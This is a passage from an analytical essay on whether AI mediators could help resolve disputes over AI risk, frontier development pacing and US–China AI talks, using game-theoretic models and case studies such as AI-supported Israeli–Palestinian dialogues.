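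Neither project tested AI mediation, so they can't show that it would fail, but they do provide a standard for comparison. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of opponents to work with or without a language model, then compare how much their best cruxes would change their forecasts and, once the answers are known, how accurate those forecasts were.

A dispute between scientists provides some encouraging evidence. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to help researchers who disagreed about how people perceive the number of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The human collaborators refined these into two preregistered studies, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged when they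 saw the results.

The project did not compare the AI-assisted collaboration with an unassisted one, so the AI may not have been necessary. Scientists sometimes change their views without it. In interviews or surveys reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Mellers and colleagues' participants could test their dispute with an experiment during the project, but forecasters of catastrophe in 2100 cannot. AI may be most useful on parts of the AI risk debate that researchers can test soon, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

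### How much risk is acceptable

People can agree on a forecast and still disagree on what to do. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe would be k times as bad as the benefits of a new AI system would be good, and that one or the other will happen. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected benefit is (1 − p) and the expected loss is kp. The system is worth building if

p < 1 / (1 + k)

The table applies this to the two groups' final forecasts.

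| How bad a catastrophe is relative to the benefits (k) | Highest acceptable risk | Concerned group (20%) | Sceptical group (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Build | Build |
| 99 | 1% | Don't build | Build |
| 999 | 0.1% | Don't build | Don't build |

The groups' disagreement about the forecast changes the decision only in the middle row. In the other two rows, they could agree on a policy without agreeing on the danger. Such agreement is plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. A mediator that asked only about the probability of catastrophe would miss it.

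The results of the experiments with citizens probably carry over best to this kind of question. How much risk to accept in return for better medicine or higher incomes is similar to the public policy questions that participants discussed, and experts have no special authority over the answer. But the formula leaves out things people may care about, including who receives the benefits, who bears the risk and whether they consented. Someone who rejects the whole calculation for that reason won't be persuaded by a mediator who proposes a different k.

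### Who slows down first

Conflicts of interest can persist even when everyone agrees on the facts and the goal. Suppose two companies each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. The table shows one company's gains in two versions of the situation, and the other company's gains follow the same pattern.

| Choices | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 4 |
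| It races and its rival shows restraint | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It shows restraint and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3 if the rival shows restraint, but racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0 if the rival races. A company will therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do. If q is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above two thirds. A common statement can help if it raises each company's confidence in the other's restraint above that level.

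The statement has to be credible, though. A company that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival shows restraint, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. Sharing test results, admitting inspectors or stopping a costly project would be more convincing than endorsing a statement.

A mediator can also reduce the risk of making the first offer. Each company could privately tell it, "We will slow down if the others do", and the mediator would announce the offers only if every company had made one, so none would reveal its willingness to the others unless they shared it. The companies would have to trust the mediator, but it need not be a language model. A language model might be more useful for drafting a definition of "slow down" that everyone could accept.

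In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies would be better off if both held back than if both raced, and both might sincerely endorse a statement saying so. But each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so the statement alone would not stop them from racing.

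Enforcement can change the payoffs. If racing always brought a penalty of more than 1, a company would no longer gain by racing against a rival that showed restraint. If inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to have the same average effect. A penalty of 1.5 that always applied would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because racing against restraint would pay 3.5 and mutual racing would pay 0.5, and a credible statement would be useful again.

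The threat of retaliation can also enforce an agreement. Suppose the companies face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 in every later one. If the chance of another round is always above one third, each company does better by keeping the agreement. This works only if each company can detect what the other has done and the first one to race doesn't win a permanent advantage. Some people expect advanced AI to give the winner such an advantage, in which case retaliation would come too late.

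Forecasts help determine which game the parties think they are in. A company that fears losing control of its own system might give racing against a restrained rival a value of 3, while one that considers the danger small might give it 5. Persuading only the second company's critics would achieve nothing, because if the company still intends to race, its rival's best response is to race too. Evidence that changed the company's own forecast could change its interests, which is one reason the dispute over forecasts matters in practice.

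### From citizens to delegates

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments spoke for themselves, whereas a company's negotiator or a country's diplomat has instructions about what to seek and refuse. These delegates may have to reject a proposal that persuades them, or may accept one that their board or legislature later turns down. If two governments each had a 60% chance of approving the delegates' text, and decided independently, both would approve it only 36% of the time. Convergence in the delegates' own opinions would therefore be weak evidence that an agreement would be reached and approved.

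Delegates also have more reason to misreport what they want. Suppose one company wants a joint pause of 12 months, its rival wants 4, and a mediator proposes the midpoint. If both answer honestly, the pause is 8 months. The first company can get its 12 by asking for 20. If the rival responds by asking for none, the result is 10 months, and the mediator has learned little about what either would accept.

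Rankings remove the benefit of exaggerating a number, but they don't make honesty the best strategy. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one voter dictate the outcome will sometimes reward a false ranking. This includes the Schulze method. Citizens in an hour-long experiment had little reason to work out how to exploit this, but a government could assign staff to it. A delegate could also write a misleading critique to make the model predict that a reasonable compromise would be unacceptable.

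Secrecy is a related problem. To find a workable deal, a mediator may need information that would be valuable to a rival, such as how advanced a company's unreleased model is or the least a government would accept. The mediator's predictions could also be sensitive, since a rival could learn a lot about a delegation's priorities from a good prediction of how it would rank 16 drafts. If delegates withhold confidential information, the mediator's drafts will reflect only their public positions.

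Parties to a dispute over AI governance also have unequal stakes. The Habermas Machine gives each participant's ranking the same weight, which suits citizens discussing a law that applies to all of them. In a negotiation over AI, a pause in development might cost one company a year's profit and bankrupt another, while people who would suffer in a catastrophe might not be represented at all. Giving each side equal weight doesn't solve this, because someone first has to decide what counts as a side, and five companies and one consumer group could be counted as six sides or two.

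One of the parties may own the mediator. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and Anthropic's staff helped test language models with Polis. Both companies have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI. Other parties would have good reason to ask what data the mediator was trained on, who could read their submissions and whether its drafts favoured its maker.

Suspicion of bias alone could reduce an AI mediator's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were less persuaded by ChatGPT after reading that it might be politically biased. The study concerned persuasion rather than mediation, and a little scepticism might make delegates read drafts more carefully. But a company's rivals would have trouble trusting its model even if it were fair. It would be more promising to let each party choose a model and have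 people from all sides review the drafts.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The nearest test in a high-stakes conflict took place from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI-supported dialogues to write joint statements. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations.

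Trust was too low to start with everyone together, so Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. Each group described its values, hopes and red lines (behaviour that could prevent further dialogue). The organisers then told the groups what they had in common before inviting them to a joint dialogue.

Participants anonymously answered open questions on Remesh, the platform that Camden Council later tried, and voted on other people's answers. Software predicted the missing votes and picked out answers with support across the groups. It used the Community Notes formula and a simpler measure called max-min agreement, which is the level of support in whichever group supports a statement least:

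a_min(s) = min over groups G of a(s, G)

The share of group G that agrees with statement s is a(s, G), and max-min agreement is the lowest such share across the groups. If 80 people from one side and 20 from another vote, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, total support is 84% but max-min agreement is only 40%. A side therefore can't get a statement through by sending more people. But adding another group can lower the score and never raise it, so it still matters who counts as a separate side.

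OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote the selected answers as clearer statements, with the aim of keeping participants' wording. Native speakers checked the statements in Hebrew, Arabic and English, and Israelis and Palestinians jointly reviewed the questions, statements and results. All participants then voted on the final statements, and no votes were predicted.

About 120 people took part in the joint stage. They agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support from every group. The highest-ranked demand was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84% support. The least popular of these called for an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion, so the process did produce some statements on contested subjects.

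Turning many answers into a few statements can take months, and language models cut that to a few hours. But one of the most useful results came from people talking. Israeli Jews had named justifying the attack of 7 October as a red line, which raised concern that nobody would be able to discuss its causes. Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders agreed that explaining why the attack happened was different from claiming it was morally right. This form of meta-agreement made further discussion possible without requiring anyone to change their view of the conflict.

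The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, not representatives of the two populations or negotiators for their governments. They could demand a ceasefire but could not order one. Most of the demands also asked others to act, so participants gave up less by agreeing to them than a government would by conceding territory or prisoners. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison and that methods like theirs tend to favour bland or abstract statements. They also published only selected results. Konya works for Remesh, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

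The project still weakens the claim that these tools work only on calm topics among strangers with nothing at stake. People took part during a war, in three languages, and accepted a process that used AI. The United Nations has also run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, including one that supported ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Negotiators who use the software this way learn what the public might accept but do the bargaining themselves, which avoids many of the problems with mandates and secrecy.

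### The dispute over pacing frontier AI

The 2026 dispute over pacing concerns how fast companies should develop the most capable AI models. People who want a slower pace may think catastrophe is likely or consider even a small chance of it unacceptable. Some companies might share those views but still refuse to slow down alone. Landemore and Tang argue that companies would accept a slower pace if they could trust their rivals, which assumes something close to the assurance game. If that assumption is right, verification and a trusted witness could make restraint possible.

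If a company expects to gain a lasting lead while others hold back, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness's evidence would need to be backed by penalties. Public endorsements can't distinguish the two cases, because a company that wants mutual restraint and one that hopes only its rivals will slow down could sign the same statement. The inspections and penalties they would accept would reveal more, because a company planning to race has more to fear from both.

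A mediator could help by replacing a general commitment to "responsible pacing" with specific conditions. Each company could privately state which limits it would accept, what evidence it would need that others were complying, and what should happen after a violation. If the answers overlapped, a language model could draft an agreement from them. If they didn't, a frank record of the differences would be more useful than a statement everyone could endorse. Companies would also need to involve competition authorities, because an agreement to limit development could break laws against collusion.

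### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had begun the work. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His remarks don't establish that the planned November meeting had taken place.

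In public, China has been less definite than the United States about what to call the technology. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which is also in the official name of the dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the term. The two governments still arranged further talks. A mediator that insisted on a clear public statement from both might have made that harder.

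The incident channel is probably closer to an assurance game than a pause would be. Both countries benefit from a warning that an AI system has escaped control, especially if they might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Slowing development is harder. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thought the summit's limited results might already be near the most the relationship could support.

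Even the channel involves conflicting interests, because reporting an incident could reveal a weakness or a secret capability. InfoCom noted in September that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring their own companies to report incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

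Negotiators can also trade concessions across subjects. The AI agreement was part of a package that included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A government might accept a notification rule it dislikes in return for something it wants on trade. An experiment that measured opinions only on the notification rule would record no convergence, even though the two sides had made a deal.

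Bessent described direct contact between the governments, not a process led by an AI mediator. Public accounts can't show whether either delegation has used AI, since officials could privately ask a language model to draft proposals or predict the other side's objections. The same applies to companies in the dispute over pacing.

The notification threshold would be a good place to try such a tool openly. Officials from each country could privately mark which of 50 invented incidents should require notification. One might be an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the countries would probably focus on this kind of harm. Software could then show which incidents both sides had marked, and neither side would have to disclose a real one.

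Each country could then have its own language model draft a rule that covers the shared cases, and officials could choose between the drafts or combine them. To check that they understood the wording the same way, the officials would separately apply the rule to 50 new incidents. If they often reached different answers, they could revise the rule before a real emergency. The exercise couldn't make either government report an embarrassing incident, but it would remove one excuse for not reporting it.
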